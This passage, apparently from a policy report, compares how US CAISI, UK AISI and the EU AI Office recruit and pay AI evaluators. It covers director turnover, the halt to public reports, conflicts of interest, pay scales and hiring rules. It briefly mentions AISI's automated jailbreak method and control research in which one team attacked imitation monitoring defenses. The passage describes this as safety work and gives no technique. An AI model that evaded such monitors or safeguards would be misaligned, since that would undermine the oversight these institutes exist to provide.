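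Burns's case probably matters more to recruitment than the 73 dismissals, which mostly affected another program and came during cuts across the whole government. Burns was the kind of person CAISI says it needs, and his employment history was known when the department picked him. Another Anthropic researcher would now have to ask whether an offer from CAISI would survive a White House review. Researchers at OpenAI or Google might ask the same, because a company's relations with an administration can change in less time than it takes to move jobs.

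Fall had experience running a federal science program and had not come from an AI company. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, worked at the Office of Naval Research and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. He resigned on July 20, after three months.

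A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. The department's April statement had not mentioned that, but called Fall "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. The department gave no reason for his departure, and Johnson could get no further details from it (*Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). These facts fit either a planned exit or a disagreement.

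Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, has been acting director since then. He had become director of NIST three weeks earlier and now does both jobs. The department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". It had still not named one sixteen weeks later, when the Associated Press published its story.

The choice of director affects even an evaluator two levels down, because the director decides which models to test first, argues for the budget and defends staff when a company or another agency dislikes a result. A candidate today can't know who will be director when the hire goes through, since technical hires take six to nine months and Burns's and Fall's tenures added up to little more than three months.

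### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes it. The pause was to last while agencies carried out an executive order on AI security that Trump had signed on June 2. CAISI could keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

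The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, objected in a letter of June 26, asking Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported a role for the NSA but wanted it to work with CAISI. He pointed to CAISI's published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had found serious security weaknesses and gave American businesses a reason to avoid the models. In November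 the center was still not publishing, although NIST's budget request promises eight published reports in fiscal 2027.

Applicants also have little information about the wider testing system, which makes it hard to judge how much the center's tests will count. The administration declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement reached in September after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

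Researchers work partly for the chance to publish. A published evaluation carries its makers' names, or at least their reputation, and later employers can read it. Two years of unpublished tests leave a gap in a researcher's public record, on top of a salary far below the market. Publication also lets outside readers catch mistakes in badly built tests, and an evaluator who finds something alarming may want the public to know about it.

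Secrecy will put off some candidates more than others. Many offensive security specialists have spent their careers on work they can't discuss, and some would welcome access to classified information that no company could give them. Withholding some details also makes sense, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. But that only justifies removing the dangerous parts of a report, and doesn't explain why CAISI should publish nothing at all, even on Chinese models that anyone can download and test.

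### A line to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI has an informal reporting line to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that politics will influence decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that the center's findings could be softened to suit the technology industry. The story gives no example of a changed finding.

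The informal chain of command may be the worst part for a scientist. Without a written record of who can overrule a result and on what grounds, an evaluator whose conclusion is removed has no easy way to learn who removed it or why. NIST attracted scientists mainly because of its political neutrality, which its staff wanted to protect in 2024.

Others argue that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The added prominence is believable. Johnson reports that by July the White House had made CAISI one of its main means of judging which new models represent a real jump in ability. A researcher who wants to influence government decisions might well prefer this to publishing careful reports that officials ignore. Extra money is more doubtful, because it has to come from Congress, and the administration had asked to increase the center's funding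 to $27 million months before the new reporting line became known.

Nobody has published how many applicants to CAISI withdrew or turned down offers, so any effect on recruitment is an inference from what researchers generally value. But a vacant directorship, no publications and an unclear chain of command probably deter some people who can easily work elsewhere.

### Hiring from the companies being tested

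Burns's removal exposed a problem that would remain under any administration. Most of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the few companies that build them, and CAISI tests those companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the center since the Biden administration, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

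One argument for keeping AI companies' former employees out is that an engineer who still holds shares in a company can gain or lose a lot of money from a test result. Engineers who sell their shares may still have friends at the company or hope to return. Kelly went to work for Anthropic after leaving the institute. Rival companies also worry because evaluators see unreleased models and learn about their weaknesses. xAI, for example, might share less with a center run by someone from Anthropic.

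Events soon after Burns's removal strengthen this argument. Straight Arrow News reports that in June the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's strongest models. If Burns had still been director, he would have been working for the department that imposed the order on his last employer, and one side or the other would have distrusted his advice.

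However, a rule against hiring people from AI companies, meant to protect the center's independence, could reduce it. People learn to get the best performance out of a model by working with the strongest ones, which are at the companies. Without such people, the center would depend more on developers to explain how to test their own products. The UK's AISI has hired from AI companies and treats experience there as an asset.

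A ban on former staff of one AI company is harder to defend than a ban on former staff of all of them. Concerns about financial or personal ties apply equally to someone from OpenAI or Google. If the ban is instead a response to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, it excludes candidates for a political reason they can do nothing about.

### What recusal and divestment can achieve

Federal ethics law already offers a middle course. It is a crime for officials to take a substantial part in a matter that would affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Small holdings are exempt, up to $15,000 for publicly traded shares when the matter concerns a specific company, but a researcher's holdings will usually be worth far more. In practice, the researcher sells the shares or does not work on that company's models.

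An official who has to sell shares can apply before the sale for a certificate that postpones capital gains tax, provided the proceeds go into Treasury securities or diversified funds. The government can't replace shares that have not yet vested. The former employer can't easily make up for those either, because a special payment of more than $10,000 to someone about to enter government normally bars that person from working on matters involving the company for two years.

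Under another rule, officials should normally stay out of specific matters involving a company they left within the past year if a reasonable outsider would doubt their impartiality. The agency can make an exception when it needs the person badly enough. Recruits can also cut ties in advance, as Christiano did when he gave up his seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to join the institute.

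Recusal works better for an engineer than for a director. Suppose a center of 22 people hires six from industry, two each from three companies. When the center tests a model from one of those companies, two of the six must sit out, which is inconvenient but manageable. If all six came from the same company, none of them could test that company's next release. Recruiting from several developers therefore makes recusal much less disruptive. A director can't step aside so easily, because most of the job is setting priorities among companies. The 2024 arrangement, with Kelly in charge and Christiano leading the technical work, avoided much of this difficulty.

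The rules have gaps even for engineers. A former Anthropic employee who is recused from Anthropic's models can still test a competitor's, and a harsh report on a competitor could help Anthropic. A second evaluator with no ties to either company could check the result, if the center has one available. The rules also don't prevent an official from joining a developer later. They mainly stop former officials from representing a new employer to the government on matters they handled themselves.

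No safeguard of this kind would reassure Burns's successors about the main risk they now face, which is that the White House could object in their first week, after they have sold shares, forfeited the unvested ones and resigned. They couldn't undo any of those steps. The department could reduce that risk at no cost by getting every political approval before asking a candidate to give anything up.

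## The UK AI Security Institute: higher pay and faster hiring inside the civil service

The British government launched AISI at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023 with an initial £100 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. AISI needed much the same people as CAISI, but ordinary civil service rules would have limited it to modest salaries and slow hiring competitions. It got permission to pay more and to hire without a competition. A few well-known researchers joined early, which made it easier to attract others.

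### A base salary and an allowance

Civil service salaries follow grades, and a department can't easily raise pay for a grade in one team without raising it for everybody. AISI keeps the grade's base salary and adds a technical allowance for people with scarce technical skills. It did this from its first adverts. A "Safeguard Analysis Lead" had a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of between £50,290 and £80,290, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*, which appeared a week after the launch. The average civil servant in London then earned about £39,000.

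By 2026 the scale ran from Level 3 to Level 7. The salaries below come from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on September 30, 2026. The last column applies the employer's pension rate of 28.97% to the base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
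| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

The pension counts for more than it might seem to. An earlier advert, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security researcher*, splits the Level 7 salary differently:

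- £68,770 base + £76,230 allowance = £145,000
- £68,770 × 28.97% = about £19,900 in employer pension contributions
- £145,000 × 28.97% = about £42,000, if the whole salary counted

A Level 7 engineer got about £22,100 a year less in pension contributions than a civil servant with an ordinary salary of £145,000. Someone who plans to stay two years may hardly notice the difference, but it is a serious loss over a career.

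The two adverts also show that AISI has not raised its total pay. It raised base salaries by 8% to 12%, depending on the level, but cut each allowance by the same number of pounds. A Level 7 engineer gained about £1,700 in pension contributions and nothing in total salary. After inflation, that is a pay cut, at a time when AI companies were steadily raising pay.

### How the pay compares

The allowance creates large pay gaps inside the civil service. The AI Security Institute's mid-2026 *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* advert offers £44,620 for a senior executive officer, a middle-ranking grade. A Level 4 engineer has a similar base salary but earns at least £85,000. A Level 7 engineer earns more than the deputy director who runs recruitment, finance and security, a post that pays at most £117,800 according to the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* advert.

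Departments could already pay technologists more through the Digital Pay Framework, a shared pay scheme for digital specialists. Thirty-six public organizations use it, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). AISI keeps its technical posts outside the civil service's digital pay rules because the jobs need deep expertise in frontier AI.

AISI is harder to compare with AI companies in London. The Stack noted that when AISI began hiring, OpenAI and DeepMind were advertising jobs with "competitive" pay and no figures. Mahmood's median for software engineers at AI companies is over $500,000 (about £385,000 at $1.30 to the pound), more than two and a half times Level 7 pay. That figure is based largely on American salaries and includes shares. London pay is usually lower, so the local gap is probably smaller, though still large. In 2026, AISI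 offered a new research chief £230,000 to £240,000, which is perhaps the best official estimate of the pay needed to recruit a senior researcher in London.

At the same exchange rate, Level 7 pay is $188,500, less than the $197,200 ceiling on the General Schedule, so CAISI could match it without any special pay authority. Higher salaries therefore can't be the whole reason AISI has so many more specialists. It also has a much larger budget, hires differently and recruits in a city where engineers usually expect lower pay than in San Francisco.

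### The legal route to faster hiring

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires departments to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition. In practice, a department advertises a post, judges every applicant against the same criteria and appoints whoever comes top. Section 12 lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, exempt appointments from this process if the needs of the service justify it, or for government employment schemes.

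AISI approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI's parent department argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent government goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the AI skills it needed. The second argument matters because a department can often fill a gap by moving an official from another team.

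The Commission and AISI then tried out "class approvals", which give AISI advance permission to hire a set number of people in a defined type of role without open competition. The Commission sets the type of role and how AISI must assess candidates, including technical and behavioral interviews. AISI can then make an offer to anyone who meets those terms, without a new case for each person. It reports its hires to the Commission, which checks that AISI kept to the conditions.

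The first approvals covered only a small number of people. AISI improved its reporting, and the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions the department could use. The Commission has since offered class approvals to other organizations. It publishes every exception it approves for directors and more senior officials (Pay Band 2 and above). The engineers on AISI's pay scale are almost certainly below that grade, so the published records cover few of the people AISI hires through exceptions.

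Direct-hire authority in the United States has a similar purpose, but OPM grants it for whole occupations across the government. A class approval is narrower and depends on AISI using it properly, so a regulator can extend it gradually and could presumably stop renewing it if AISI staff began hiring their friends.

### How long hiring takes

According to the Civil Service Commission, the people AISI wants to hire are used to going from application to onboarding in about a week. That sounds faster than is typical in that job market. The Commission gives no figure for how long AISI's own hiring takes.

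AISI's process almost certainly takes longer than a week. A candidate for the red team, which attacks models' safeguards, can expect up to six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioral interview and a final interview with senior leaders. Before appointing anyone, AISI must also complete a criminal record check and the baseline personnel security standard, which checks identity, work history and the right to work in the UK. A few weeks would be quick for all this, but even two or three months would be shorter than the six to nine months that rebuilding.tech gives for technical hires in the US government.

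Class approvals save time only before and after the interviews. AISI can approach a researcher directly, consider applications as they arrive and make an offer without waiting for a formal competition to finish. Its specialist talent team looks for people at AI companies and startups and goes to conferences to meet them. Four of the eight vacancies on the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* page in October 2026 were open calls for expressions of interest, which give AISI a list of interested people before it has a particular post to fill. In one of them, the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for people who could help control future AI agents, the talent team promises to get in touch if a suitable role comes up.

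AISI has also dropped some civil service hiring practices that put outsiders off. Government interviewers often want each answer in a set order (situation, task, action, result), and candidates can do badly just because they don't know the format. AISI doesn't require this format, even for non-technical jobs.

### Why well-known researchers came

Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, played a leading part in setting up AISI and became its chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023 to join AISI as a research director. He started in April 2024, after a few months of travel, and later became chief scientist. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he joined because he thought research on making AI safe was moving too slowly and governments had a large role in getting developers to coordinate.

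Irving had expected to give up technical research for policy advice, because he thought the best safety research needed the models and computing power of an AI company. He came to think he had been wrong. Some experiments work best inside a company, but the safety teams there tend to choose from a narrow set of approaches, which leaves plenty for outsiders to try. This matters for recruitment because other researchers at AI companies probably make the same assumption and never apply. Irving wrote this while looking for his successor, so he had a reason to describe the job warmly.

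Researchers need models to study, and AISI's agreements with AI companies let its staff test models before release. Few employers outside those companies can offer this. Staff also have priority access to the UK's public supercomputing program, which is worth over £1.5 billion, and can publish their research. CAISI's staff also see unreleased models but can't currently publish their results.

AISI asks for a limited commitment. Its cyber researcher advert set a minimum of 24 months at four days a week, and its 2025 *Research Director* advert set a minimum of 12 months with three days a week in London. AISI said it might be able to arrange the research director job as a secondment, in which a person's usual employer lends them out and takes them back afterwards. Academics can join without giving up their posts. Chris Summerfield, one of the research directors, still leads a laboratory at Oxford.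 But someone who stays a year may spend the first few months learning how government works and the last few looking for, or returning to, other work.

The Stack also asked a recruiter, Ellie O'Shea of Trident Search, whether specialists would take these jobs. She expected some would, partly because more of the people she spoke to wanted their work to benefit others. She added that a security clearance makes someone more valuable to later employers. People who leave AISI can therefore earn back some of the salary they gave up, though mainly if they want to work in security.

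### Staff, money and results

AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). Its total headcount is less certain, because an advert from spring 2026 gives around 250 people and the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert, published in June, gives about 200. A loss of 50 people in two months would probably have attracted attention, so the higher figure may include secondees, contractors or unfilled posts. On either count, roughly half the staff work in non-technical roles in policy, operations and national security.

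The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives a budget of £66 million a year, several times CAISI's $10 million. That is £264,000 to £330,000 per person for a staff of 200 to 250, and it has to cover research grants and outside work as well as salaries. If 100 technical staff earned £110,000 on average, the middle of Level 5, their salaries and pension contributions would come to about £12.8 million, or a fifth of the budget. Raising each of their salaries by £30,000 would cost another £3 million before payroll taxes. AISI could probably find that money, so government pay policy seems to limit its salaries more than the budget does.

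The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI may get some of this money, but the announcement doesn't specify how much.

AISI's staff have tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that they have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They also built Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent testers now use, including some in the United States. This was an unusually productive use of a few engineers, because every tester who adopts Inspect avoids writing similar software.

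Other work depended on rarer skills. The red team invented an automated method for getting past safeguards, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. When AISI began research on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to, no developer had such protections to test, so its researchers had to split into two sides, one building imitation defenses and the other attacking them. Irving writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun using this kind of monitoring, though he doesn't credit AISI for this.

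Continuity has helped too. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Tracking that change requires a team that can run comparable tests for more than a year. Ministers also use the staff's work directly. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter that had briefed him on the danger of AI systems that improve themselves without human direction.

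Most of these counts come from AISI or its department. They show that other governments and the companies wanted to use the recruits' work, but they don't measure how much safer any model became.

### Departures and pressure on pay

AISI's leadership changed almost completely in 2026. Irving announced he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit research organization. Oliver Ilott, the senior official responsible for AISI, moved in August to run the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung gave up her full-time jobs at the end of September because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

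AISI also changed directors. Adam Beaumont, the director in December 2025, had joined only a few months earlier, according to his *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). AISI was advertising his job by June, and Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, held it by November.

These departures look less disruptive than CAISI's. Neither Irving nor Leung blamed pay or politics, and both kept a connection, Irving as an adviser and Leung as vice-chair. De Zoete already knew the government's AI work, and Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, had been at AISI since it began. Still, Irving and Leung were among those whose names had helped attract the other staff. Their public statements also don't show how many ordinary engineers have left.

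The advert for a pay and reward lead is better evidence that AISI has trouble keeping staff below senior level. The recruit would work on the technical allowance, retention and special cases for senior staff, all of which the advert describes as "top priorities" for AISI's director and technology chief. AISI would be unlikely to describe the job that way if it were keeping its engineers easily. The job pays £44,620 and involves designing pay packages for people who earn up to three times as much.

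In June AISI also advertised for a chief research officer at £230,000 to £240,000, at least £85,000 more than Level 7. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert lists an employer pension contribution of £66,631, about three times what a Level 7 engineer gets. That is 28.97% of £230,000, so the whole salary counts towards the pension.

The chief research officer and the director are "equal co-leaders" of AISI, but the chief research officer would earn at least £67,500 more than the director, whose salary was £100,000 to £162,500. AISI evidently thought it could find a good administrator at a civil service salary but not a leading AI scientist. It may have been right, but in November its published list of leaders had a new director and two research directors but no chief research officer, so either the job was still vacant or the new chief had not started.

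The workload is growing faster than the published staff numbers. Burnham wants AISI to help write international standards, offer evaluations to AI companies and share its expertise with other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want it to support Britain's private AI testing industry, but warn against overstretching the technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. Engineers who joined to do research may leave if standards meetings take up most of their week.

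### Is it fair to other civil servants?

An operations manager at AISI may earn half as much as an engineer, even though the engineer relies on operations staff to buy computers and arrange access to models. AISI's higher pay could also draw staff away from the rest of government, which wants digital and cyber specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, up from 5%. Security engineers who defend hospitals or the tax system may reasonably ask why testing AI models pays more, and if they move to AISI, the government pays extra without gaining any specialists.

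The usual reply is that the allowance pays for a skill rather than status. Grades don't change, and a department can reduce or remove the supplement if the skill becomes common. This is a fair reason to pay an AI researcher more than an administrator with the same base salary, but a weaker one for a cyber researcher, whose skills other departments also need. AISI adds most to the government's total expertise when it recruits from companies and universities.

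### Has open competition suffered?

Open competition guards against patronage and finds good people the recruiters have never heard of. A talent team that looks for candidates at AI safety conferences will tend to meet people who already share its views about the risks. Class approvals could make this worse, because they let AISI hire someone it knows without comparing them with others who might have wanted the job.

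Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said it had helped AISI "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles flexibly. AISI still advertises many of its technical jobs, and several rounds of testing make it hard to hire a friend who can't do the work. The tests do less to prevent AISI from hiring people with a narrow range of opinions, and outsiders can't easily check for that because the Commission publishes only the senior exceptions. Publishing how many people AISI hired under class approvals, and what kind of employer they came from, would cost little and identify nobody.

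### Nationality and security clearance

AISI can consider nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, which gives it a much larger pool of candidates than CAISI, since US federal jobs mostly go to citizens. Non-technical staff must meet the normal civil service nationality rules. According to the chief research officer advert, the alternative route for foreign candidates who don't meet those rules needs extra approvals and can delay the start date.

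Security clearance is a separate obstacle. Technical recruits need only the baseline check to start, but AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and some roles need higher clearance. The residence rules apply to both that check and the higher "security check". A researcher who has just moved from California could therefore attack a company's safeguards in the first week but might have to wait years to see intelligence on who else is trying to break them. The rules are reasonable, because investigators can't easily vet a life spent abroad. As a compromise, AISI lets such people start on less sensitive work, which is better than losing them but leaves the most secret work to a smaller group.

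Some management jobs are more restricted than research jobs. Applicants for deputy director for talent and operations had to already hold an active security check. This probably ruled out most people who had built a recruiting team at a technology company, which was the experience the job called for.

### Closeness to the AI companies

AISI's red team advert highlights colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and AISI tests all three companies' models. This creates the same conflicts of interest as at CAISI, and the case for hiring such people anyway is also the same. The red team's work gives some reassurance, because its job is to break the companies' safeguards and researchers build a reputation by succeeding.

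AISI depends on the companies more through its access to models than through its staff. It has no legal power to demand a model, so a company that dislikes a report can stop sharing. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and it took 17 days to restore access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The British government can't guarantee that access. This interruption did little harm to research, but a longer one would hurt recruitment as well as testing, because early access to the strongest models is one of the few things AISI can offer to make up for its salaries.

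## The EU AI Office: legal powers first, specialists later

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission's digital department (DG CONNECT), has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, access the models for evaluation and order fixes. AISI, by contrast, can test a model only if the developer agrees. The AI Office can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, as Christoph calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had fewer than 40 people when these powers took effect.

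Under the law, the office should escalate gradually, starting with a request for documents. If the documents aren't enough, it can test the model itself, through the provider's normal interface or with access to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. Lawyers can draft the request for documents, but only someone who has run such tests is likely to notice when a company's safety report omits an important test.

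The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a November open letter in which three think tanks pointed out that the law's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, which requires specialists as well as legal powers.

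### Counting the staff

Published staff figures for the safety unit differ. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 on July 28. Two days later, a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gave 38, plus 34 in the regulation and compliance unit and 145 in the whole office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units at 71 together, one fewer than the sum of the official's figures for them.

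Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told a member of the European Parliament in June that the safety unit had "over 40" people, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The New York Times put the number at about 40 in late September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

These figures are mostly consistent. The total of 145 covers six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. The small differences for the safety unit could come from staff turnover, or from whether a count includes trainees and staff on loan. About a quarter of the office works on the safety of the most capable models, and about half works in the two units that enforce the Act. The safety unit probably has fewer than 38 evaluators. Virkkunen said only that most of its staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity,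 which could mean little more than 20 people, compared with over 100 technical staff at AISI.

The office has also grown more slowly than the Commission planned:

| Date | Staff in the whole office | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Not yet open | More than 140 from June 2024 |
| December 2024 | About 85 | More legal and policy staff |
| May 2025 | 100 | 140 by the end of 2025 |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | 35 more by the end of 2025 |
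| July 2026 | 145 | 38 more in 2027 |

The first row comes from the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, gave the December 2024 figure of 85 in European Business Review and thought only about 30 of them worked on the AI Act. The 2025 figures come from Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

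The office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had announced for its first day. If it had hired all 35 people it wanted in late 2025 and lost nobody, it would have had about 160 staff by the start of 2026, but seven months later it had only 145.

Soares reports that the office's next 38 posts are only a Commission proposal and depend on the EU's 2027 budget. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the office as already expanding by 38 people. In November 2025 the plan was for 53 more people, Bertuzzi reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025).

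### What the Commission offers a specialist

In July 2026 the European Commission invited people to express interest in about 40 jobs during 2027 (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). All the recruits would be contract agents, who are fixed-term employees with lower standing and usually lower pay than permanent officials. Three of the four advertised profiles (technology specialist, legal officer and operations specialist) are in function group IV, the highest of the EU's four groups for contract agents, which normally requires a university degree. The fourth, paralegal, is in group III.

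The call doesn't specify how many of the 40 would be technology specialists. That profile covers ten kinds of expert, including people who attack models' safeguards, chip specialists and economic forecasters, so each kind may get only one or two posts.

Candidates must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. The procedure then goes like this:

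1. The candidate registers in a general database run by EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, and separately fills in a form for the AI Office, by September 8, 2026.
2. When a post opens, recruiters search the forms for the best matches.
3. They may invite a match to sit EPSO's computer-based multiple-choice test, to come to an interview, or both. A candidate must pass the test before starting work.
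4. The successful candidate provides proof of qualifications and has a medical check.
5. The recruit moves to Brussels on a one-year contract, which the Commission can renew up to a total of six years.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee an offer, and the Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short. An engineer who applied in August 2026 could wait until well into 2027 without knowing whether the job would exist. AISI's candidates avoid most of that wait because of its class approvals.

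The contract is short even for this field. Contract agents in these groups spend their first nine months on probation, according to the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), an advert for an administrative assistant in the compliance unit. That leaves only three months of the first contract. Time in any EU institution counts toward the six-year limit, so someone who has already spent two years on a similar contract elsewhere may have only four left.

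That assistant may help organize recruitment for the office's enforcement work, including screening applications and following up with candidates. Filling the post is sensible, but the advert closed only three weeks before the deadline for the 40 jobs.

### What the pay is worth after tax

The July call does not list salaries. Transformer found a range of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's job postings in autumn 2025. The top of that range may be for posts more senior than contract agent. Within a function group, pay depends mainly on previous experience.

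EU employees pay no national income tax on their salaries. They pay an EU tax instead, at rates that rise in bands from 8% to 45%. Before calculating the tax, the EU deducts pension and insurance contributions and a further 10% for expenses. The lowest bands are also wide, so on these salaries the tax is roughly a tenth of gross pay or less. The contributions are around another 15% of gross pay. An employee therefore keeps about 80% of a salary at the bottom of the range and 75% at the top. People who move to Belgium for the job usually also get an expatriation allowance worth 16% of basic salary.

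The table compares the result with AISI's pay scale at $1.30 to the pound. The take-home figures are rough estimates for a single person, after tax, social insurance and pension contributions.

| Job | Gross salary | Take-home pay | Take-home pay with expatriation allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, lowest advertised | $55,000 | $44,000 | $53,000 |
| AI Office, highest advertised | $120,000 | $90,000 | $109,000 |
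| AISI, bottom of Level 3 | $84,500 | $61,000 | None |
| AISI, Level 7 | $188,500 | $111,000 | None |

Before tax, AISI's Level 7 pays 57% more than the best AI Office job. After tax, a German or Spanish engineer who moves to Brussels on the highest salary takes home almost as much as a Level 7 engineer in London. A Belgian doesn't get the allowance for recruits from abroad and takes home about $21,000 less than the Level 7 engineer. The tax advantage matters less for younger recruits, because even with the allowance, the lowest AI Office salary leaves them below AISI's lowest technical pay.

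Neither body pays nearly as much as the AI companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but aren't competitive for people with AI expertise. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blames rigid pay scales that leave little room to improve an offer.

More money alone wouldn't change that, because EU-wide staff rules set the pay scale and a manager in the AI Office can't add a supplement like AISI's technical allowance. The supplement itself looks affordable. Paying 40 specialists an extra €50,000 each would cost €2 million a year before contributions, compared with the €46.5 million budget that Transformer quotes for the office.

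### Nineteen months without a scientific adviser

The office's hardest job to fill was lead scientific adviser, who would guide its testing of general-purpose models. Argument over the post began before the Commission advertised it. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission was looking among its own staff.

Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that this was a mistake. They doubted that any EU institution already employed a leading AI scientist, and pointed out that the British and American institutes had recruited researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI. Their main argument was that the adviser would influence whom the office later recruited, and that good scientists would be less willing to join if the adviser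 wasn't one.

An internal candidate could start quickly and would know how to get a decision through the Commission. That may be enough for a manager, but an adviser who judges tests of frontier models has to understand the tests.

The Commission opened the adviser post to applicants in November and December 2024. It received "dozens of applications", according to Kroet, but had not filled the post by May 2025. It preferred a European, though EU rules allow exceptions to the citizenship requirement. In 2023 the Commission had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, but she withdrew after politicians including French President Emmanuel Macron objected. An American or British scientist considering the adviser post would probably have known about this.

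The safety unit also had no permanent head for the first year and a half after the office opened, so people joining it could not know who would run it. Matthieu Delescluse took over in December 2025, as Bertuzzi reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). He had two decades of experience in digital policy.

By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate as adviser, about 19 months after applications closed. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he is a professor at Oxford who works on verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, including one with an element of chance, will behave as intended. Petropoulos and Reddel got the outside scientist they had asked for, though not one from a frontier AI company. He arrived just as enforcement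 began, too late to influence the hiring of the unit's first 38 or so people.

### Specialists who said yes

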